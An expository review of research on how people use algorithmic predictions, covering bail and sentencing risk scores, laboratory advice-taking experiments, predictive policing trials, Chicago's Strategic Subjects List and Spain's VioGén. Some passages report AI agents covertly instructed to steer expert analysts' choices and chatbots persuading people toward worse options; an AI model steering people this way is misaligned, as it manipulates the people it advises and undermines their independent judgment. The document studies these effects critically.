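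Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They imposed supervision about 13 percentage points more often and conditions on drugs or alcohol about 9 points more often, while their colleagues relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment helped people stay out of trouble, these judges would have had better results even without predicting better than the formula. That would be a good reason to value them and to let judges choose the conditions of release, but not necessarily to let them overrule the score.

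The contrast with Dane County is therefore smaller than it looks. Angelova and colleagues studied a formula that was built for the city and sorted defendants well, and their comparison did not depend on its threshold. Dane County had a national tool that sorted the county's defendants poorly and a threshold that made the tool's recommendations harsh. The Dane County judge may also have been one of the better judges.

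### Virginia's judges had other aims

Bail judges in Angelova's city, unlike sentencing judges, may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so an override that raises this risk is a mistake by the law's standard. In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off for recommending diversion with those just above it. The two groups were otherwise almost identical, but those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

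Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Across the state, low-risk offenders received shorter sentences and high-risk offenders longer ones, and total incarceration stayed the same. There was no solid evidence that reoffending fell. The tool's influence seemed to decline over the years, which suggests that judges did not find it very useful.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed it. The judges may have known the risk and still thought that a 19-year-old deserved another chance, but someone who scored them only on reoffending would call that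 leniency a prediction error.

When judges used their discretion, they were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulate what would happen if judges strictly followed the recommendations, and find that incarceration would fall overall but young defendants would receive longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that reoffending would have risen slightly.

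Pennsylvania's sentencing tool had even less influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges have overwhelmingly ignored the tool's recommendations since it came into use in 2020, and argues that personal distrust of such tools does not explain why.

### Recommendations that protect the judge

Virginia gave judges a risk tool for sex offenders that could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they may face headlines and lose an election if they release someone who then commits a murder, but rarely face either for detaining someone needlessly. The researchers suspect that this imbalance explains the fall in sentences, because a low score may have protected judges from blame for leniency they already favoured.

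Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendations, and they probably changed their decisions because they could share the blame if things went wrong.

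Public pressure can also push judges towards a tool's harsher advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of missed hearings and new arrests changed little, so following the tool more often seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

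An agency that controls the recommendation can change decisions without new evidence about the people concerned. US immigration officers used a risk tool to decide whom to detain, and in June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override the tool, although it now recommended detention far more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release someone.

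Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that studies of courts show no sign of over-reliance on predictive tools. That seems right for judges, who are independent and can ignore a recommendation without risking their jobs. It is less reassuring about officials who have supervisors, as many users of predictive systems in government do.

### What happens when judges follow the advice more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, compared judges by how often they followed the tool's recommendations to release defendants. About 15% of the judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the advice often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

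Judges who usually followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. The reoffending rate among all defendants assigned to the judges, whether released or not, was no different, so the additional releases do not seem to have led to more crime. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more often.

This study is the strongest evidence in favour of giving release recommendations more power. However, it compared judges who chose how much to follow the tool, and a judge who follows it reluctantly under a new rule may behave differently from one who agrees with it. The study also covers only recommendations to release, so it does not support following recommendations to detain.

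Other comparisons point in the same direction but provide weaker evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies in which adopting risk tools was associated with small falls in incarceration and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, for example because counties often change their bail policy when they buy a tool.

### Child protection, where a score changed outcomes

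The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. When staff had access to a risk score, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. In Dane County, by contrast, a score had no measurable effect.

One likely reason is that the decision to investigate a family matters more than the decision to set bail. An investigator who visits a home can find a danger that nobody had reported and arrange help, whereas bail changed the behaviour of only about one defendant in 20. The consequences of a false alarm also differ. A needless investigation can be frightening and intrusive for a family, but it usually ends when the investigator finds nothing. Unlike needless bail, it also produces new evidence about whether the score was right.

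Staff may also have learned more from the score than judges learn from the PSA. A judge can read a defendant's criminal record, which supplies most of the PSA's inputs, in a minute or two. A family's history with public agencies may run to many pages that nobody has time to read while a report is waiting, so staff can learn something new from a score that summarises it. The score might even help staff who do not follow it, by leaving them more time to discuss what the caller said. Caseworkers' overrides in child welfare have sometimes improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities.

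These explanations are plausible, but the trials differ in so many ways that no one can say which matters most. A tool should have the best chance of improving outcomes where it summarises information that staff would otherwise miss, and where their decision leads to an effective intervention.

### Assistants that do not predict

A 2026 trial in Pakistan included 1,559 judges, far more than any of the court studies above, but it gave them an AI assistant for their work rather than forecasts of what defendants would do. Access to the assistant did little without training. The trial did not test whether judges would follow an accurate risk score, but it suggests that courts should not expect much from installing a tool without training judges to use it. Training may matter for risk scores too, since most of the judges in Angelova's study relied on the wrong additional facts.

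The Los Angeles pilot of Learned Hand, a tool that helps judges with drafting, also concerns assistance. A court can evaluate such a tool by the time it saves and the errors it introduces, but these measures don't show how judges respond to a forecast.

### Which role the evidence supports

A tool that is only advisory has little effect, whether its advice is good or bad. Limiting the tool to advice probably prevented some needless bail in Dane County, but it led to worse decisions in the city Angelova studied, where the formula was better than most of the judges who overrode it. A county therefore needs to compare the tool with its own judges before deciding how much power to give it.

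Where that comparison favours the tool, the best-supported next step is to make release the default when the tool recommends it, while a judge still decides every detention afresh. This would target decisions like those in the city Angelova studied, where judges overrode a recommendation to release in about one case in ten, or roughly 3,800 cases over the study period. It would also give judges some protection from blame, which Albright's results suggest is part of what they need. The immigration case shows the risk of letting the agency alter the default quietly, so any change to the thresholds should be made public and lead to a new test.

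Requiring judges to give reasons will not be enough to screen out bad overrides. "He lives out of state" is easy to write and easy to verify, but in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, it was one of the facts that led weaker judges to make mistakes. The court would have to record the reasons, track how the people each one applied to behaved after release, and tell the judges the results. Angelova and colleagues recommend regular feedback of this kind.

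A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would have trouble identifying them. A typical judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people, so chance alone could easily move the judge's failure rate by 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the formula. Even after more than three years, a court could not reliably tell many individual judges apart, although the researchers could estimate how many judges in total were better than the formula.

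Angelova's results also give some support for letting the algorithm decide, since automatic decisions would have led to fewer failures at the same release rate. But that conclusion holds only where the law gives the judge a single, measurable aim. In Virginia, automatic decisions would have removed the judges' leniency towards young defendants, which was a choice about punishment that could not be derived from a forecast of reoffending.

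None of these tools made the final decision in court, so the evidence for letting them decide cases consists of estimates. Where the law allows, a county could get direct evidence by letting a tool decide a random share of low-risk cases and allowing it only to order release.

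## Laboratory experiments on how persuasive a prediction is

Field studies can show how often judges follow a tool, but no court would let researchers give its judges false scores. In a laboratory, researchers can give participants advice that is wrong on purpose, show two groups the same case with different advice, or tell one group that the advice came from a person and the other that it came from a machine.

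### Measuring how far advice moves people

Most of these experiments follow a procedure called the *judge-advisor system*, in which the "judge" is whoever makes the decision. In a typical version, used in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants give an answer and rate their confidence in it. They then see a message from an AI and can revise their answer.

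If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight on advice*:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a volunteer puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 20%, sees a tool's forecast of 60%, and revises her answer to 32%. She has moved 12 of the 40 points towards the forecast, so the advice has a weight of 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises research finding that people tend to give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own.

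The right weight depends on how large the volunteer's and the tool's errors are. Suppose the volunteer's estimates are typically off by 20 points and the tool's by 10, and that the errors are independent and not systematically too high or too low.

| Weight on advice | Typical error of the final answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 14.3 points |
| 0.5 | 11.2 points |
| 0.8 | 8.9 points |
| 1 | 10 points |

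The best weight here is 0.8. At 0.3, the advice helps her considerably, yet she still does worse than the tool would alone.

For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people switch to the advised answer. People can only switch when they initially disagree with the advice, so the rate across all cases understates how often they switch when they disagree. If they disagree in 35% of cases and switch in 7% of all cases, they switch in one out of five disagreements.

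### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The model was more accurate than the human in every version of the experiment. But people became less willing to bet on the model after watching it make mistakes, while watching the human make mistakes did not make them less willing to bet on the human.

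Logg, Minson and Moore seemed to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph, and relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants did not see how the advice turned out, whereas the aversion appeared in people who had seen errors. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose one forecaster, while Logg's could combine two opinions. Someone might give a model's estimate a weight of 0.6 and still refuse to let the model make the whole decision.

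Later research suggests that people's reactions to algorithms also depend on the task. Appreciation is more common when a task looks objective or statistical, and aversion when it seems to need empathy or moral sensitivity, according to the summary in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also links aversion to ethical worries about high-risk decisions and a low tolerance for a machine's mistakes. A bail decision has both kinds of feature, because it involves a statistical forecast and a person's liberty.

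*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field. Logg's team found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their judgments less accurate.

Dietvorst and his co-authors later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A court might therefore get more use out of a score if it lets judges depart from it within narrow limits than if it asks them to defer to it completely.

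### Predicting reoffending with machine help

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers to predict whether real defendants would reoffend within two years, showed them a computer program's prediction, and let them answer again. The volunteers changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. The researchers had told them that the program was right 68% of the time, and suspected that this modest figure explained the small effect. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) suggest another reason: the volunteers had already committed themselves to an answer.

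Green and Chen (2019) compared volunteers who received a risk assessment with others who did not. The assessment made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm, which is consistent with giving good advice too little weight. False positives fell for both Black and white defendants, but the benefits were uneven because participants followed the algorithm more readily when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. A tool with identical error rates for both groups could therefore lead to unequal decisions.

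Green and Chen also found that a risk assessment can change how much people care about risk compared with other considerations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that this can undermine a policy's goals even when predictions improve. For example, a sentencing judge who sees a risk score first might give less thought to the defendant's youth, even though the score doesn't measure how much leniency a young person deserves.

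Agudo and colleagues tested whether the timing of a system's advice affects people's judgments. They based their task on RisCanvi, a Catalan system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and shows officials its rating before they record their own view. In the first experiment, 150 volunteers in Spain each judged three criminal cases by reading seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

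In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing its assessment gave the rating that the testimony supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. Seeing it first helped by about as much in the two cases where the AI was right. Of the people who did, 63.2% got both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it.

The experiment gives only weak support for making officials record their own view before seeing a prediction. Among people who judged first, 43.2% gave the right rating after seeing the wrong assessment and having a chance to revise, compared with 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, people who judged both before and after seeing the forecast were the most accurate, so the reform is still worth testing in courts.

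Only 25 of the 150 volunteers adopted the AI's wrong verdict. Another 67 moved to "medium". In a criminal trial, a juror who thinks guilt moderately likely should acquit, so a wrong assessment that only makes jurors unsure would lead them to acquit some guilty people but convict few innocent ones. In a second experiment with a scale from 0 to 100, a wrong suggestion of guilt raised the average rating of innocent defendants from 18 to 28, still far below what a conviction requires. A ten-point increase could matter more at a bail hearing, where the threshold for acting is lower.

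A system's recommendation may also change how much evidence people demand. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before they say "yes". In their experiment with 290 participants, some used a system that recommended an answer, and others used one designed to help them weigh possible answers. Both groups performed equally well overall, but the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required, which changed the kinds of error they made. Experts were affected as much as novices. This is troubling for courts because the law, rather than the design of a system, is supposed to set the standard of proof.

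### What mock jurors do with machine evidence

Lay judges in Japan decide verdicts and sentences together with professional judges. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked members of the Japanese public to choose between prison and a suspended sentence for a woman who had killed her husband. An experienced judge and an AI trained on case law always recommended opposite sentences. On a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison), the average answer was 3.43 if the husband had abused her and 5.20 if he had not. Whether the judge or the AI recommended prison made no detectable difference, and a second experiment with another killing gave the same result.

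The participants may have found both sources equally persuasive, or they may have ignored both. Because everyone received two conflicting recommendations, the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. A group that saw only the AI's recommendation, and another that saw none, would have done so. (More than half of the 1,735 people in the first experiment also failed a check on whether they had read the case properly, which left 787 for the main analysis.)

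Experiments on forensic evidence come closer to the problem that proposed Rule 707, a draft American rule, addresses: machine evidence offered without an expert. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes an experiment on an algorithm that compares marks on bullets. The researchers varied whether a firearms examiner used the algorithm and whether jurors saw photographs and charts. Jurors heard from an examiner in every case, so the experiment can't show how they would judge a match presented without one.

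In *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors heard a human expert whose testimony pointed to guilt. Each additional point of satisfaction with the expert's explanation was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty vote, which would raise a 50% chance of voting guilty to 65%. Whether the expert had a doctorate made no significant difference. The experiment did not control how satisfied jurors were, though, so those who already believed the defendant was guilty may have liked the explanation more for that reason. If satisfaction does affect votes, requiring an expert to explain a system's output could make unreliable output more convincing unless the other side can expose its weaknesses.

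### Wrong advice and fluent argument

Persuasive advice would do little harm if people could tell good advice from bad, and there are signs that they partly can. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when the algorithms performed better than humans on average, and when they had to decide quickly. It also cites Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when their insights were less valuable. People may know roughly how good a source is without knowing which of its answers to reject.

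In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested AI advice that was almost always wrong. They asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which a language model was likely to invent. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, with 812 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

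| | No AI | AI available | No AI, with payments | AI available, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

With these payments, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. People with the AI almost never declined to answer, were right much less often, and felt far more certain than people without it. The payments made them consult the AI slightly less and improved their accuracy, but did not restore their willingness to admit ignorance. In another experiment, the advice appeared unasked, and the share of people declining still fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake. Because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, the results don't measure whether AI advice helps on average. They show that feeling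 more confident after reading an answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

A recommendation that comes with an argument can persuade people to make a better or a worse choice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank, and disclosing the bank's interest, did not weaken its influence. Advice from people who had a financial incentive to persuade was significantly less effective.

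AI agents can also influence specialists. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 50 experienced data analysts an AI agent and asked them to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Each analyst had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers instructed each agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without misrepresenting the data.

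The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Because that preference was random, they would have matched it about 50% of the time without any influence, so the agents changed roughly 36% of the choices. Among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent argued against their choice, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. This weakens any legal safeguard that relies on officials' explanations, such as the one in the Loomis ruling, because an official could sincerely present a machine's reasoning as independent support.

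Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The effect on the analysts' final advice was also smaller. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the overall effect on recommendations was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis. The final advice depended heavily on the calculated results, which left less room for argument.

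Explanations do not reliably help people to reject bad advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that ChatGPT swayed people's moral judgments whether or not it gave reasons. It also notes that people infer an adviser's expertise from its track record, its experience and even its confidence. A language model can express a guess as fluently as a fact, so its tone may lead people to trust it more than its record justifies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less factually accurate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

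Explanations are more useful when the reader can check them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for cases in which a court may rule for the claimant because the defendant never responded. It compares the claimant's documents with the legal requirements and supports each recommendation with quotations from the file. For requirements that take a lot of searching, the assistant reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. Adding fluent reasons to a risk score would probably not bring the same benefit, because a reviewer can look up a quotation in seconds but can't check a forecast that way.

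Dietvorst's results show that people who watch a system make mistakes may abandon it even when it predicts better than they do. This complicates showing people a system's track record, which otherwise seems like a better safeguard. A court could instead show judges the tool's error rate beside their own for similar cases. This would help them decide how much weight to give the tool, because the best weight depends on both error rates.

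### Accusing someone of lying

Most people are reluctant to call someone a liar. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues tested whether an algorithm would change that. They collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained an algorithm that classified about 66% of them correctly. More than 2,000 other participants then judged whether statements were true, knowing that half were false.

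Without the algorithm, participants were right 46% of the time and accused the writer of lying in only 19% of cases. When everybody received the algorithm's prediction, 13% accused the writer if it predicted a true statement, and more than 40% did if it predicted a lie. In a version where participants could choose whether to see the prediction, only about a third asked for it. Of those who asked and saw a prediction of a lie, 84% accused the writer.

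The prediction itself seems to have made the people who requested it more likely to accuse someone. Members of another group could request a prediction but never received one, and those who asked were not especially inclined to accuse anyone. This suggests that the people who asked were not simply more suspicious to begin with. The prediction may have let them share the blame for an accusation, as a recommendation of leniency may do for bail judges.

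The rise in accusations in this experiment was partly an improvement, because participants had been accusing far too few people. Outside the laboratory, lies may be much rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements at a border post are false and the algorithm is 66% accurate on both true and false statements. It will flag 33 lies and 323 true statements, so if an officer accuses everyone it flags, about nine in ten accusations will be wrong.

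A prediction can also influence the person it describes. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants faced a version of Newcomb's problem, in which they could give up a guaranteed reward in the hope that a predictor had foreseen this and left them something better. Across several scenarios, 10.6% gave up the reward when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. Their choices could not change a prediction that had already been made. A defendant who believes that a system has already foreseen his failure might also see less point in trying to avoid it, but a game about rewards is not enough evidence to conclude that.

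### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these studies are members of the public who will never meet the person they judge. Agudo and colleagues defend using lay participants by citing earlier research in which they and professionals behaved alike. But a judge who makes a mistake may face an appeal, a newspaper story or an election, rather than the loss of a few cents that a volunteer faces. Those pressures could lead a judge to check a score more carefully or to follow it to avoid blame.

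The effect of expertise is also inconsistent. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), less experienced investors moved further towards an AI's advice than experienced ones, who nevertheless expressed more moral trust in it. Stated trust is therefore an unreliable guide to how far people will follow a system, which is a reason to measure changes in their answers as well as their attitudes.

Experiments that vary what an AI recommends to sitting judges would be more informative. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) varied only Pakistani judges' training and access to an AI assistant, so the trial can't show whether judges would notice if the assistant's draft were wrong.

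Volunteers in laboratory studies also typically see a short list of relevant facts in the same format every time, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, whereas judges read police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments of varying quality. A tool might help more in court because distractions don't affect it. It might also do more harm, because a wrong score is harder to notice in a thick file than beside seven witness statements that all contradict it. Mock jurors in these studies usually decide alone and within minutes, while real jurors hear lawyers on both sides attack the evidence and then debate it among themselves.

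Dietvorst's participants could see all of the model's mistakes, but a bail judge who follows a tool sees only the mistakes that come from releasing people. If people lose faith in algorithms mainly by watching them fail, judges should distrust recommendations to release more than recommendations to detain. The judges in Angelova's city did the reverse, so something else must have influenced them more, at least in that court.

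## Trials and audits of crime prediction in policing

Police use predictions at an earlier stage than bail judges, who already have a defendant before them, to choose where officers go and whom they watch or protect. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) separates forecasts about places from scores about people. A place forecast marks small areas where crime is likely, and officers drive there when they have time. A score about a person puts someone on a list, and officers may then visit that person, watch them or treat them as a suspect, or send patrols past the home of a likely victim. A wrong place forecast mostly wastes patrol time, though residents may face needless stops. A wrong score can put suspicion on a harmless person or leave someone in danger without protection. The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone covers only scores about people.

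### Three trials of forecasts about places

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested software in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It divides a police area into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the rate of crime in each box at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate, estimated from the past year, and the sum adds risk for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of the i-th crime. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks.

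Every day, the software and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes for each shift. To compare their accuracy, the researchers counted crimes in boxes that patrol officers knew nothing about. In the Maidstone division of Kent, each set of boxes covered about 0.11% of the area. The software's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes, and the analyst's contained 6.8%. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the figures were 4.7% and 2.1%.

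The test of whether forecasts reduce crime took place only in Los Angeles. On each of 510 days across three divisions, officers received either the software's map or an analyst's at random, without being told which. Crime was lower on days when officers spent longer in the boxes marked on the software's map. At the usual amount of patrol, the estimated effect was 4.3 fewer crimes per division each week, or 7.4%. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

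The 7.4% comes from comparing days with more patrol and days with less, not software days with analyst days, and nobody assigned patrol time at random. Officers visited the boxes when emergency calls left them time, so a day with little crime may have given them more time for the boxes. Comparing software days directly with analyst days shows a much smaller difference. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst.

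The estimated reduction is also suspiciously large. A typical division had about 58 crimes a week. If 5% of them happened in the software's boxes, that is about three, so to prevent 4.3, patrols would have had to stop every crime in the boxes and some elsewhere. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a police car may refrain from crime for hours, which could produce such an effect, but the trial did not test this. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing services, and three more sat on its advisory board. Kent Police later cancelled its PredPol contract, saying it had been "challenging" to show that the programme reduced crime.

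A 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared forecasts with ordinary crime maps. Three districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month, while three similar districts received maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money for overtime patrols. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

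With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The districts with forecasts also used them differently. In two, under one commander, officers stopped people for minor violations, asked about local burglaries and questioned neighbours after a crime. Property crime there was 35% lower than in the comparison districts for the first four months. In the third, officers concentrated on drugs and truancy, and crime did not change significantly. Monthly patrol effort fell by more than 60% over the trial, and the early reduction disappeared. The forecasts may have contributed little to that reduction, since the flagged blocks hardly changed from month to month and an experienced officer could probably have named many of them.

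*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ways for officers to use a crime forecast. For every eight-hour shift, software picked three squares, each about the size of a city block, in each of 15 districts. In five districts, officers simply heard about the squares at roll call. Five others also sent a marked car to patrol them, and five sent an unmarked car. Another five districts policed as usual, without the software.

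During the three months devoted to property crime in Ratcliffe's *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, the districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the squares than the model predicted without the cars. The difference was about three crimes per district and could be due to chance (p = 0.208). The other two approaches did not help, and none of the three reduced violent crime in a second three-month phase. The comparison districts had neither the software nor a dedicated car, so even a clear success would not have shown whether the software worked better than sending a marked car to three blocks chosen by a sergeant.

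### Why an accurate forecast need not reduce crime

A correct forecast prevents a crime only if officers are nearby at the time and their presence deters the offender. Suppose a division has 60 burglaries a week and the areas flagged on a map contain 5% of them, or three. If officers are nearby for half of those three and deter half of the burglars they are near, they prevent an average of 0.75 burglaries a week. A map that is twice as accurate would raise this to 1.5. Doubling the time officers spend in the flagged areas would have the same effect without new software.

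Rare crimes make the problem worse. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a method that finds six future killers among 100,000 people, where the old method found one. That is a 500% improvement, but police would have to work with 100,000 people to reach the six, and might not change what any of them does. Officers may also ignore the forecast. Some in Philadelphia thought the software clashed with what they knew about their own streets. Officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place every day was boring, so the developers had added some randomness to the software's selections, which made its forecasts less accurate.

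### How patrols change the data

Patrols can also distort the records that police later use to check a forecast. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a week. Nobody reports these offences, so police learn of one only by making an arrest. The force has ten cars, and each car leads to arrests for 5% of the offences in its district. By chance, the records begin with 11 arrests in district A and 9 in B. A system predicts more crime in whichever district has more recorded arrests, and the force sends eight cars to that district and two to the other.

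| | Arrests on record in A | Arrests on record in B | A's share of arrests on record | A's share of offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 9 | 55% | 50% |
| After 1 week | 51 | 19 | 73% | 50% |
| After 10 weeks | 411 | 109 | 79% | 50% |
| After 52 weeks | 2,091 | 529 | 80% | 50% |

The system correctly predicts more arrests in A every week, so an auditor who had only the police records would give it a perfect score, even though the districts are identical. If the force instead sent cars in proportion to past arrests, A would keep getting 55% of the cars, and so producing 55% of the arrests, indefinitely. The auditor could never tell from the records that the first week's difference was luck.

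Burglary is different because victims usually report it whether or not a patrol car is nearby. So if patrols prevent burglaries in the predicted areas, the forecast looks less accurate. In Southwest Los Angeles, the share of crimes in the areas the software flagged fell from 4.7% to 3.9% when officers patrolled them, though a drop that small could be due to chance. Ratcliffe and colleagues reported accuracy only for districts that did not use the software they studied, because patrols might have affected the figures elsewhere.

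The measured accuracy of a system already in use may therefore be too high or too low, depending on how police learn about the crime. A force can avoid both errors by regularly withholding some forecasts from its officers, as Kent did throughout its test, and by checking those forecasts against crimes that the public reports.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom a model rated as especially likely to become homicide victims. The first version of the model used only two facts about each person: how many people arrested with them were later killed, and how many people arrested with any of their co-arrestees were later killed.

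Three of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) were killed within a year, about 233 times the rate among residents with no criminal record. But the city had 405 homicides that year, so the list included fewer than 1% of the victims.

Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations by commanders at police performance meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them the commanders did not mention the list. In most districts, officers were told only to make contact with the people on it. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, and the city's homicide trend did not change.

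The only significant difference in gun violence was that people on the list had 2.88 times the odds of being arrested for a shooting, a result based on only nine arrests. The police explained that after a shooting, officers looked for possible suspects in what had been a list of potential victims. The arrests may have solved shootings, but the study could not show how many of the people arrested were guilty.

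The model's developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.7% because it covers more kinds of outcome over a longer period. If "involved" includes being arrested, officers who search the list for suspects would also raise the figure.

### Spain's scores for victims of partner violence

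Spain's VioGén system rates the risk to women who have reported a violent partner or former partner. A police officer answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour, and the system produces a risk level. Women with higher levels get more protection, which can include regular patrols near their home, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements. A missed case can lead to a death, while a false alarm mainly takes up police time.

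*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, reports that about 8% of women whom a police algorithm scored as "negligible" risk and 14% of those it scored as "low" risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the algorithm had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the victims had negligible or low scores.

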